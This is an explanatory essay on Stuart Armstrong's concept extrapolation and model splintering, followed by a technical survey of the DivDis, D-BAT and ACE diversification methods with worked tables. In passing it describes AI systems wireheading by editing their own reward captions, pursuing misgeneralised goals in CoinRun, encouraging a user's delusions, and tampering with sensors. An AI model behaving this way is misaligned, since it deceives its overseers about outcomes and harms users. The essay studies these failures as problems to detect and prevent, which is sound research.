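Concept extrapolation is Stuart Armstrong's remedy for what he calls model splintering, where the concepts used to state a goal work in one model of the world but stop applying clearly in a richer one. Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried since 2020 to work out what an AI should do in cases its designer did not think of. The introduction to his online series *Concept Extrapolation* describes it as learning a concept in a narrow setting and applying it safely in a wider one, a skill that people have to some degree.

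### Mass, and being alive

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives the example of inertial mass, which needed a Newtonian universe to make sense. For Newton, one number determined both how much momentum an object had at a given speed and how strongly it resisted a push. In relativity these come apart by powers of

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

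where $v$ is the object's speed and $c$ the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is 1.25. A one-kilogram object then has the momentum Newton would expect of 1.25 kg. It resists a sideways push like 1.25 kg and a push from behind like 1.95 kg, and to someone travelling alongside it is still 1 kg. At the speed of an airliner, all these numbers agree to about one part in a trillion, so nobody's earlier use of "mass" had distinguished between them.

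Concepts that people care about can splinter too. Suppose a hospital in 1900 had taught an AI to keep patients alive by showing it patients labelled "alive" or "dead". A beating heart and a working brain went together in almost every case, because neither lasts long without the other. Ventilators later let doctors keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and heart-lung machines let surgeons stop a heart while the brain survived. The old labels don't determine whether the AI should count the patient as alive in either case.

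This differs from vagueness. A patient in her last minutes was a borderline case of "alive" in 1900 and still is. The patient on the ventilator is a problem because two signs of life that used to agree now conflict. Armstrong places such changes on a continuum. At one end is repainting a car, which obviously leaves it a car, and at the other are changes in basic physics, after which it may be quite unclear how to apply the concept.

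### The formalism

*Model splintering formalism*, an early version that Armstrong has mostly replaced, defines a model as three objects:

$$M = (\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{E}, Q).$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments the model covers, and $Q$ is a probability distribution that describes how the features are related. In the example from the interview, the features are the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and $Q$ is the ideal gas law. A richer model adds the type of molecule as a feature and uses the van der Waals equation instead.

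To compare two models, one translates each model's predictions into the other's features. For a mole of nitrogen or carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation predict pressures that agree to within half a per cent. In one litre, the ideal gas law gives 24.9 bar for both gases, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. Because these predictions differ, the van der Waals equation exposes an error in the ideal gas law as well as adding detail. It would only have added detail if the predictions had matched everywhere.

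A goal can be translated in the same way. Let $R$ be a reward in the old model, and let $q$ be the map that takes a situation described in the new model and drops the extra detail. Armstrong calls a new reward $R'$ a refactoring of $R$ if

$$R'(e) = R(q(e))$$

for every situation $e$ that the old model covered. In the hospital, let $h$ be 1 if a patient's heart beats and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the same for her brain. Then

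$$R_\lambda = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,b$$

gives 1 for the living and 0 for the dead of 1900, whatever number between 0 and 1 we choose for $\lambda$. For the patient on the ventilator it gives $\lambda$, and for the patient whose surgeon has stopped her heart it gives $1-\lambda$. The reward has splintered, because refactorings that agree on all the old cases disagree on new ones that really occur. When the splintered concept is a goal or a reward, Armstrong speaks of value splintering.

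The definition needs one more condition, because "alive, except for whoever is in bed 12 next Tuesday" also fits every old label. Without a restriction, every goal would splinter at every moment. Armstrong therefore counts only natural refactorings, meaning those that can be defined simply from the old reward. He admits that "simply" is loose, although the whole definition depends on it.

In a series of follow-up posts, *Generalised models*, Armstrong restated the theory using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies maps between structures. By 2022 he was unsure how useful this was. He told Filan that the formalism could describe any change of world model, which also made it easy to construct toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. The formalism provides a precise vocabulary for the problem but does not predict which real concepts will extend well.

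### Generate, then choose

In Armstrong's plan, the AI first generates several goals that fit its training data, and then it or its designers choose among them. His toy example on the AXRP podcast is an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the AI can edit the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable person. It should then notice that expression and text no longer go together, and produce one candidate reward based on each.

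Armstrong thinks people pay too much attention to choosing between candidate objectives. If an AI trained on videos of happy people has narrowed its objective to either making people happy or making more such videos, most of the problem is solved, because someone can tell it which to pursue. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate, but Armstrong expects an AI with a good model of the world to find the right one fairly easily. "Make videos" will always fit the data best, since the data are videos, but "make people happy" fits them far better than anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. In 2022 he called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

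For the second step he lists several options. Designers can ask a person, which he regards as a stopgap for current systems. They might also rule out wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the measurement of its own reward, as the AI that edits the captions does. He gave 40% odds that a formula could define wireheading without referring to human values. A third option is for the AI to be conservative and pursue a mixture of the candidates, for example by maximising the sum of their logarithms:

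$$\log R_1 + \log R_2.$$

Because of the logarithm, neglecting either goal sharply lowers the sum. If the AI has 100 units of resources and each reward equals the units spent on it, the sum of the logarithms is highest when the AI spends 50 units on people and 50 on videos. With 49 wrong candidates and one right one, the right goal gets 2 units. That may be enough if resources are vast, and Armstrong thinks a wide range of trade-offs would lead to very good worlds. But a generator that produces many wrong candidates takes resources away from what people want.

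Mixing candidate goals works badly when the goals are opposed. Armstrong says that human flourishing can coexist with a goal of making paperclips but not with a goal of causing suffering. He calls the mixture more of a placeholder than a full method.

### One diagnosis for several problems

Armstrong sees splintering behind several problems that alignment researchers usually discuss separately. One is an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent's goal refers to things missing from its new picture of the world. For example, an agent told to protect human beings might come to describe everything as quantum fields. Another is Goodhart's law, because optimisation separates a measure from its target. The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) draws on work on Goodhart's law, wireheading and hidden failures in medical imaging, as well as the main papers on goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong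 also regards misgeneralised and misspecified goals as versions of one failure, in which the designer did not convey what she meant.

The diagnosis fits the example of the diamond and the camera well. "The diamond is in the room" and "the camera shows a diamond" agreed until a thief held a photograph of the diamond up to the camera. The diagnosis fits less well when a score is noisy. If a program picks the highest-scoring of a thousand answers, that answer may have won because of a random error in its score rather than a rival concept that someone could name and reject.

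Misspecified goals cause more trouble. If labellers regularly mark a subtle harm as harmless, every concept that fits their labels perfectly includes the mistake, which rules out the intended concept. The AI would have to consider concepts that fit the data slightly worse, as Armstrong already requires for "make people happy". But the more misfit it tolerates, the more candidates it has to choose from. The older distinction between correct and flawed rewards therefore still helps in deciding whether to search among the concepts that fit the labels or to distrust the labels.

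### Is there a single right extrapolation?

Armstrong told AXRP that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes has several. "Temperature" has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. He suspected that physics makes extrapolation look more clear-cut than it is, because we may have forgotten the alternatives that physicists discarded. The example of "mass" supports his suspicion. Physicists now mostly use the word for the value that someone moving with the object would measure, but they could have kept it for the ratio of momentum to speed.

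He does not believe there is a single right answer for values. People have many conflicting urges towards fairness, and over time societies distilled some of them into equality before the law. They might have arrived at something else from the same urges. He argues that because there is no finished human value system to discover, theory cannot show either that alignment must succeed or that it must fail. He is looking for any one of a family of extrapolations that people would find adequate and could survive.

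Armstrong's favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote that sentence did not intend this, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. However, the people who call the extension a success live after it happened. An AI that had asked the writers in 1776 whether it was acceptable might have been told that it was not. Armstrong recognises that deciding whether a concept has extended well is itself a value judgement, so that judgement has to be extrapolated too.

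He also notes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and everything else. The worst disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where that gap is missing. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, the concept would be much harder to extend. He suggests, among other things, not creating such borderline cases, so that no one falls on the boundary even though it stays as blurred as before.

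Filan objected that the candidates might include absurd ones that nobody can rule out. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, grows nearly every day, so the world keeps entering states that no AI has trained on. Everything Filan has done so far fits both "he wants a high bank balance" and "he wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that". Philosophers call this the problem of "grue", an invented colour that is green until a set date and blue afterwards.

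Armstrong replied that the odd candidates would tend to cancel out, because for each one in which Filan stops valuing human life tomorrow, there is another in which he values it twice as much. If today's value is 1, candidates of 0, 1 and 2 average to 1. But Filan pointed out that one could equally pair "the same as today" with "the opposite of today", and the average of 1 and −1 is 0. The result depends on the prior, meaning which candidates one treats as equally likely.

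Armstrong would base this prior on simplicity, on the fact that human values don't usually reverse for no reason, and on what people say about how they would want their values to change. These are reasonable sources, and scientists rely on similar assumptions when they expect the sun to rise tomorrow. But the last two are facts about people, so the method requires a good deal of knowledge about human values before it can extend them.

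### Noticing that a concept has splintered

An AI can't generate candidates for a split it has not noticed. Armstrong learned about this from a simple image task in which each picture shows two copies of a digit, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could equally use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled data narrows down the options. If the AI sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should split the concept differently.

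The AI can therefore find only the splits that occur in its data or that its model of the world predicts. The AI of 1900 would have had no reason to ask whether "alive" meant having a beating heart or a working brain until it saw a ventilator or worked out that someone could build one.

An AI could also miss a split in a concept by learning gradually. Suppose it first learns about hearts and takes "alive" to mean "the heart is beating". When it later learns about brains, that definition still gives a clear answer for every patient, so nothing seems wrong. It will see the problem only if it goes back to the original labels, which fit a definition based on the brain just as well. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to compare each new model of the world with its training situation, not with its own latest interpretation.

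Some features never vary in training. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones sees no robots, so it might replace everyone with smiling humanoid machines. Armstrong has suggested penalising the AI for moving such features far from their training values. But the date and the length of the blockchain also stayed within a narrow range during training, and an AI that avoided new dates could not do anything. Somebody has to tell the AI which of these features matter, and as with Filan's bank balance, that requires knowing what people care about.

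### Asking people

When Armstrong and his co-founders introduced their company, Aligned AI, they called solving value extrapolation necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. In *General alignment plus human values*, he argues that it is necessary even for an AI with a modest task, such as making an exact copy of a strawberry. A very powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, so someone has to specify which effects count as large or dangerous. If its work shifted the Earth's balance slightly, the planets' orbits would be noticeably different in a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if effects were measured by the mass involved, so the AI needs human values to treat the deaths as important and the change in orbits as unimportant.

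Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, agreed that a safe AI needs to know something about human values but disagreed that it needs to know all of them. He suggested that it could ask people what they want, as a well-motivated personal assistant would. If the answer depended on the order of its questions, it could ask how people wanted to be asked, and if that failed too, it could pick at random or take an average. Another reader thought an AI could learn from ordinary videos which actions almost everyone finds uncontroversial. It could then do things like make its supervisor a cup of tea, but in a hard moral dilemma it would do nothing and leave the decision to her.

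This would cover many everyday cases. It is harder to apply to the patient on the ventilator, where doing nothing means leaving the machine on and the supervisor may have no settled view to report. Her judgement may also be unreliable in a situation she has never encountered. Armstrong remarks that human feedback is reliable exactly when it points towards people's real values, but this helps only someone who already knows what those values are. Another worry in the same discussion is that AIs may become persuasive enough to change what people conclude. Shah hoped that an AI could warn its user that an argument was one-sided, but his critic replied that the counterarguments could be just as manipulative.

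Armstrong was optimistic partly because he thought humans had shown some skill at extending their values. A reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* doubted that this skill would transfer. The reader argued that people extend their values while surrounded by others of similar power, whose cooperation they need and who can usually stop them before they do great damage. We know very little, the reader added, about how well anyone extrapolates without those checks. Armstrong replied that he did not put much weight on the point, except as something to investigate.

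Others asked whose values the AI would extend and how anyone would know that the method had worked. Armstrong wants to satisfy one person first and then generalise. He compared judging success to planning a moon landing in 1968, when engineers had to combine many partial tests. One such test might be whether an AI can run a school well from a list of moral principles. Researchers would also need to try hard to break the method, and to have a theory of how it behaves in extreme situations. His questioner thought that everyone in the field already wanted most of this, except for the theory of extreme situations, which the questioner expected to be about as hard as understanding how machines generalise at all.

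### Would an AI that can do science need this?

*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, an online essay, argues that much of the worry is unnecessary. Scientists have to keep several hypotheses in mind, update them on evidence and design efficient experiments to separate them. They also work with many overlapping models, from particle physics to economics, and have to recognise when one no longer applies, so they deal with splintered models all the time. According to the essay, an AI can improve itself to a dangerous level only if it is good at science, in which case it can also handle splintering. If such an AI finds a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, it should see that its past rewards fit two goals, and find out which one was meant.

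This is a good argument about the ability to notice a split. The essay restricts the rest of the argument to value learners, which are AIs that already try to find out what people want and act on it. It predicts disaster for an AI with a fixed goal written by humans. The restriction is essential because an experiment can settle which of two theories is true, but it gives no one a reason to care about the answer. An agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level may understand that its designers meant the coin, but asking them would not help it reach that goal.

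Yudkowsky made the same distinction between understanding and wanting in his note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, applies it to language models. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet it has encouraged them. The page concludes that no one knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues one particular concept out of all those it has.

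A value learner has a reason to ask, since its goal refers to what people want. But "what people want" is also a concept learned in ordinary conditions, and it can splinter. If a drug could make people want anything, the AI would have to know whether those wants counted. The essay expects a value learner to stay cautiously within the range where its picture of human preferences holds, and to do research to widen that range, but concedes that the first such systems might be strong in the hard sciences and weak at understanding people. Its author knew of no way to get all the required caution from a neural network alone.

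Concept extrapolation is open to the same objection, though less so if the designers build the AI in separate parts. One part could generate candidate rewards, and the designers could choose one and train or program another part to pursue it. Their choice would determine what the second part is rewarded for. As with the original CoinRun agent, it would depend on the training whether that part came to pursue the chosen reward or only something that coincided with it during training.

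### The programme since 2023

The primer came out in June 2023. That September, Armstrong and colleagues reported in their CoinRun paper that an agent using their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) can extend an underspecified goal correctly. Shallow Review, an undated survey of AI safety research, lists Armstrong among those working on guiding a model's weights during pretraining, the stage before developers train it to behave as an assistant.

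In 2022 Armstrong worried most about getting the right goal onto the list of candidates. By 2026 a language model can readily list several things that "keep the patient alive" might mean, at least where people have written about the problem. The other half of the plan now looks harder, because it is much less clear how to make a system act on the meaning its users choose. Armstrong told Filan that whether human values can be extended safely was far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. He and his colleagues began with image classifiers because those were the easiest systems in which to deliberately create cases where one concept applied and another did not.

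## How can a classifier find the different concepts that fit its training data?

For example, a developer might take photographs of faces, put a red bar under every smiling face and a blue bar under every frowning one, and label the first kind "yes" and the second "no". Expression and colour then predict the labels equally well. Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the labels in training but isn't what the developer meant. Here the spurious correlation is complete because the two features go together in every labelled picture, so the labels don't determine how to classify a smiling face above a blue bar.

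HappyFaces, a benchmark from Armstrong's company Aligned AI, uses his example of faces with "happy" or "sad" written across them. The expression and the word always match in the labelled pictures but conflict in some of the unlabelled ones. A program has to use both sets to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. The benchmark averages the two classifiers' accuracy over all four combinations of expression and word. A program that classifies the word perfectly and guesses the expression scores 75%, so only a higher score shows that a program has learned something about both.

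The mix rate is the share of new cases on which the concepts differ. A low mix rate makes the task harder, because few of the pictures given to the program distinguish the concepts. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

### Why one model is not enough

A network trained in the ordinary way usually learns whichever feature is simplest. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten digits where each digit had its own colour. The networks learned the colours and ignored the shapes, so their accuracy on digits in random colours was only 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

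*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier trained on them can learn to look for the drain, and will then do badly on untreated patients.

Separately trained networks tend to find the same simple feature, so diversification trains several models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on new data. These models are often separate final layers, called heads, on top of a shared network.

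New, unlabelled pictures make the search manageable. Infinitely many functions fit a set of labelled pictures, but there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to answer yes or no to ten new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two functions as the same if they give the same answers on the new data. Most of the 1,024 lists of answers don't match any concept a person would recognise, so the training loss has to favour disagreements that reflect recognisable concepts.

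### DivDis: independent answers

The obvious loss would reward two heads for giving different answers. Lee and colleagues point out that a head and its exact opposite disagree on every new picture but rely on the same feature. Their method, DivDis, therefore tries to make the heads' answers statistically independent, so that knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. It does this by minimising the mutual information between the answers $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ on the new data:

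$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(\hat y_1{=}a,\hat y_2{=}b)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y_1{=}a,\hat y_2{=}b)}{p(\hat y_1{=}a)\,p(\hat y_2{=}b)}.$$

If each head outputs "yes" half the time, this is one bit when the heads always agree or always disagree, and zero when their answers are independent and so agree on half the pictures.

There is a cheap way to get zero. A head that says "yes" to every new picture is independent of any other head, because its answer never varies. Lee and colleagues add a term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, that penalises a head if its share of "yes" answers strays from an expected share, usually the one in the labelled data. The full loss is

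$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled data, and the two $\lambda$s set how much the other terms count. With more than two heads, the middle term adds up the mutual information of every pair, and the other two terms add up over the heads. All heads train at the same time.

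Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. They removed every labelled picture in which bird and background conflicted, so the two were perfectly correlated in the labelled data. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a classifier handles worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using a few new labels to pick one of the two ordinary networks raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%.

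### D-BAT: opposite answers

Pagliardini and colleagues train their models one after another. In their method, D-BAT, the first model trains normally and probably learns the simplest feature. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on new data. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to "yes", the penalty for each new picture is

$$\mathcal{A} = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

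The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models give different answers if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first model is 95% sure of "yes", the penalty is 2.35 when the second model is also 95% sure of "yes", and 0.10 when the second is 95% sure of "no".

Training a second model to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible on the new data gives an upper limit on how wrong the first could be there. The concept that the developer meant also fits all the labels, so it can't disagree with the first model more than the most extreme such model does. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a result for two features that predict the labels equally well. If the first model uses only one feature and the new data consist of combinations absent from training, the second model will use only the other feature.

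On the coloured digits, the better of the two D-BAT models reached 90.2%. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the label depended on the vehicle. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, while D-BAT scored 73.3%. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, D-BAT's score fell to 58.0%.

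D-BAT models can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five kinds of photograph and tested them on other kinds. Ordinary groups were often more than 90% confident in their joint answer, while most of the D-BAT groups' confidence scores were below 70%. Unlike ordinary training, D-BAT trains the networks to disagree on unfamiliar pictures.

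### ACE: a few confident disagreements

Colour and expression may agree on most new pictures, and a method that makes the heads disagree more often than the concepts do will push the heads away from those concepts. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, require disagreement only on the pictures where the heads already disagree most. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) implements the first half of Armstrong's plan to generate candidates and then choose among them. The only assumption the developer has to supply is a lower bound on the mix rate. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and a patent is pending.

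Suppose two heads have begun training on the faces with coloured bars, and the developer has ten new pictures. Both heads rely mostly on colour, but the second relies slightly more on expression than the first because they started from different random weights. The third and fourth columns of the table show the probability each head gives to "yes". The last two columns show the probability of each kind of disagreement, which is one head's probability of "yes" multiplied by the other's probability of "no".

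| Picture | Face and bar | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 yes, head 2 no | Head 1 no, head 2 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smile, red | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | smile, red | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | smile, red | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 4 | smile, red | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | frown, blue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 6 | frown, blue | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
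| 7 | frown, blue | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 8 | frown, red | 0.80 | 0.55 | **0.36** | 0.11 |
| 9 | smile, blue | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.08 | **0.38** |
| 10 | smile, blue | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With a lower bound of 0.2, the developer assumes that at least two of the ten pictures are mixed. By default, ACE divides the bound equally between the two directions of disagreement, so it chooses

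$$k = \lfloor 10 \times 0.2 / 2 \rfloor = 1$$

picture for each. It takes the largest number in each of the last two columns, which means picture 8 for "head 1 yes, head 2 no" and picture 9 for the reverse.

ACE then treats these disagreements as if they were correct, by giving the two pictures pseudo-labels. On picture 8, head 1 trains towards "yes" and head 2 towards "no". On picture 9, head 1 trains towards "no" and head 2 towards "yes". The loss is the usual cross-entropy against these labels:

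$$\underbrace{-\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.45}_{\text{picture 8}}\;\underbrace{-\ln 0.85 - \ln 0.45}_{\text{picture 9}} \approx 1.98.$$

The other eight pictures contribute nothing. The derivative of this loss with respect to a head's raw score is the head's probability minus its pseudo-label. For head 2 that is 0.55 on picture 8 and −0.55 on picture 9, while for head 1 it is −0.20 and 0.15. The gradient for head 2 is therefore about three times as large. Head 2 has to lower its score for a frown with a red bar and raise it for a smile with a blue bar, while still getting every labelled picture right. Learning to recognise expressions is a simple way to do this. If head 2 learns to do so, it will also output "yes" for picture 10, which never had a pseudo-label.

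ACE repeats the selection on every batch of pictures and raises the bound gradually from zero, so the first few pseudo-labels go to the clearest disagreements. When one kind of disagreement is much rarer than the other, Daniels and colleagues rank both columns together. With a bound of 0.3, the three largest numbers in the table belong to pictures 9, 8 and 10, which are the only mixed pictures.

The bound can also be too high. With a bound of 0.4, ACE would have to find two pictures for each direction, but only one picture has both a frown and a red bar. One of the heads would therefore get a false pseudo-label on some other picture, however well the heads had learned the two concepts.

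### What each loss assumes about the mix rate

A loss suits the task only if no wrong pair of heads can score better than the right pair. This table shows the penalty each method gives to a pair that has learned colour and expression correctly and assigns 99% probability to each of its answers. It assumes many new pictures, where half the answers are "yes" for each concept and the two kinds of mixed picture are equally common. The units differ between columns, so penalties can be compared only within a column.

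| Mix rate | DivDis (bits) | D-BAT | ACE, lower bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 4.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For DivDis, the right pair is ideal only if the concepts are independent in the new data. With balanced concepts, this means a mix rate of 0.5. If 80% of people smiled and 80% of bars were red, the mix rate would have to be $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. D-BAT penalises the right pair for every picture on which the concepts agree, so it suits only a mix rate of 1. ACE suits any mix rate at which each kind of disagreement is at least as common as the lower bound ACE sets for it. Daniels and colleagues prove all three results for two heads. They add that a loss can meet this standard and still be useless, since ordinary training doesn't penalise the right pair but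 doesn't find it.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that the two older methods, D-BAT and DivDis, work best on different data. In an experiment with points on a square, the true concept depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre, and the first model has learned to separate top from bottom. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the true vertical boundary. DivDis, in a version that trains its heads in sequence, finds a diagonal 45 degrees off, because a diagonal makes the second model disagree with the first on exactly half the points. At 0.75, the DivDis boundary is still about 34 degrees off. At 0.5, DivDis finds the vertical boundary, but D-BAT's second model becomes the exact opposite of the first and gets the labelled points wrong. On pictures of digits and vehicles, both methods lost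 up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix rate moved away from their best value.

In practice, a developer can reduce this problem by giving the disagreement term a small weight. With a small weight, D-BAT scored 73.3% on the digits and vehicles, even though digit and vehicle were unrelated in the new pictures. But the right weight depends on the mix rate, which the developer doesn't know.

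### How ACE performed

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets with complete spurious correlations, five made up of pictures or simple points and one of text. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured accuracy on both concepts. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best when the true rate was 0.1, but got worse as the rate rose, presumably because it used only a small part of the available disagreement. With a bound of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods at every rate from 0.5 upwards and did poorly below that. DivDis performed at its own best at a rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a rate of 1, as the theory predicts.

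In another test they used the original Waterbirds data, where a few labelled birds appear against the wrong background. The labels match the birds slightly better than the backgrounds, so these results don't show how well the methods work when the correlation is complete.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 70.9% | 90.7% |
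| DivDis | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 33.1% | 68.7% |

The difference between ACE and DivDis on birds is small compared with the variation between DivDis's runs, which had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. ACE has a clearer advantage in its other head, which learned the background much better than DivDis's did, so the developer gets two usable concepts instead of one usable concept and one partly learned one. With the lower bound of 0.1, however, ACE hardly improved on ordinary training for the worst group of birds.

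Tuning also affects these comparisons. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% for DivDis on Waterbirds, but they tuned it using labelled pictures from the test conditions. Daniels and colleagues tuned ACE and DivDis without such labels, which is closer to what a developer who has none would face. Their D-BAT models averaged 60.2% on birds over all the test pictures, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7%, so D-BAT may perform better than it does in the table.

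Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on measurement tampering, a problem much like that of the diamond and the camera. Several sensors measure the outcome of an AI agent's actions. In a trusted set of examples, the sensors are always right, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" are completely correlated. In an untrusted set, the agent may have interfered with the sensors. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones, which made up about a tenth of the untrusted cases.

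The agent never tampers when the outcome is really good, so only one kind of disagreement can occur here, and the researchers gave ACE pseudo-labels only for that kind. The scores measure how well each method ranks real successes above fakes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. On stories about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985. On a second set of stories, ACE clearly beat DivDis and two simple baselines but again fell short of the best method, which scored 0.961.

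Unlike ACE, the best method trains on cases in which the sensors contradict one another, which suggest that someone tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. ACE might still be useful against an agent careful enough to avoid such contradictions. The experiment didn't test that, and both its language models were small, with 350 million and one billion parameters.

### Choosing between the heads

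A developer who has trained several heads still has to find out which one she wants. If two heads have each learned their concept cleanly, one label on a picture they disagree about is enough to choose between them. In DivDis, Lee and colleagues sort the new pictures by how much the heads' answers differ, and ask a person to label only the most disputed. On pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity portraits, DivDis did better with 4 labels than two other ways of training on the new labels did with 128.

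Labelling at random is less efficient. If 10% of the pictures are mixed, a developer would need to label 22 at random to have a 90% chance of including a mixed one.

According to an old and probably untrue story, the Pentagon trained a network to detect tanks in forests, but all the photographs with tanks had different weather from those without, and the network learned to detect the weather. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this mistake with pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. Their method produced a second classifier, and they compared the pictures on which it disagreed most with the first. The two most extreme pictures were enough to show that one classifier was detecting tanks and the other brightness.

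A developer can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used a technique that highlights the parts of a picture each head relies on. When a picture joined a digit and a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew that the label was about vehicles could immediately choose the second head. This doesn't help if neither head has learned the intended concept.

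### Disagreement about the wrong things

Heads can fit the labels and disagree on new data without learning a second concept. If the person in picture 8 wears glasses, head 2 could match its pseudo-label for that picture by learning "red, unless the person wears glasses". Daniels and colleagues list disagreement over unrelated features as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the lower bound.

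Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in D-BAT. If the new pictures look different from the training pictures, perhaps because they come from another camera, the second model can learn to recognise the camera. It then classifies the old pictures by colour and reverses that rule on the new ones.

Benoit and colleagues prove that training more heads can't rule out such failures. For 1,000 new pictures, there can be 1,999 classifiers that all fit the training labels, even though no two agree on more than half of the new pictures and none does better than guessing on them. Diversification works in practice because networks learn some features more readily than others, and researchers who use it rely on people's concepts being among the features that networks learn readily.

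This makes the choice of network important. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods. The best choice differed between datasets, and switching to the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The network that scored highest on a standard image test did badly in every case. Adding heads didn't make up for a worse network. With the second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

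Which network works best also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled pictures to go with the same labelled ones. With the first set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple network and 56.7% using a more elaborate one designed for images. With the second, the simple network scored 55.4% and the elaborate one 77.0%. A developer therefore can't choose a good network first and collect the unlabelled pictures later.

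One way to estimate the lower bound for ACE is to try several values. If a bound is higher than the true mix rate, ACE has to assign false pseudo-labels, and the loss on held-out data should rise. Daniels and colleagues suggest using the highest bound that causes no large rise. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on real ones, but they chose the threshold for a "large" rise while looking at the test results, so that threshold may not carry over to other data.

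### When borderline cases are common

ACE trains on confident pseudo-labels, which pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" into regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts have their boundaries there too. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the world falls into clusters that very different learners would all discover. This is plausible for cars and trucks, since few vehicles are halfway between the two, but doubtful for harm, because borderline cases such as cruel jokes and slightly unfair deals are common. A large collection of incidents may have no gap near the boundary of harm, and ACE would then tend to move its boundary to wherever the collection has few examples.

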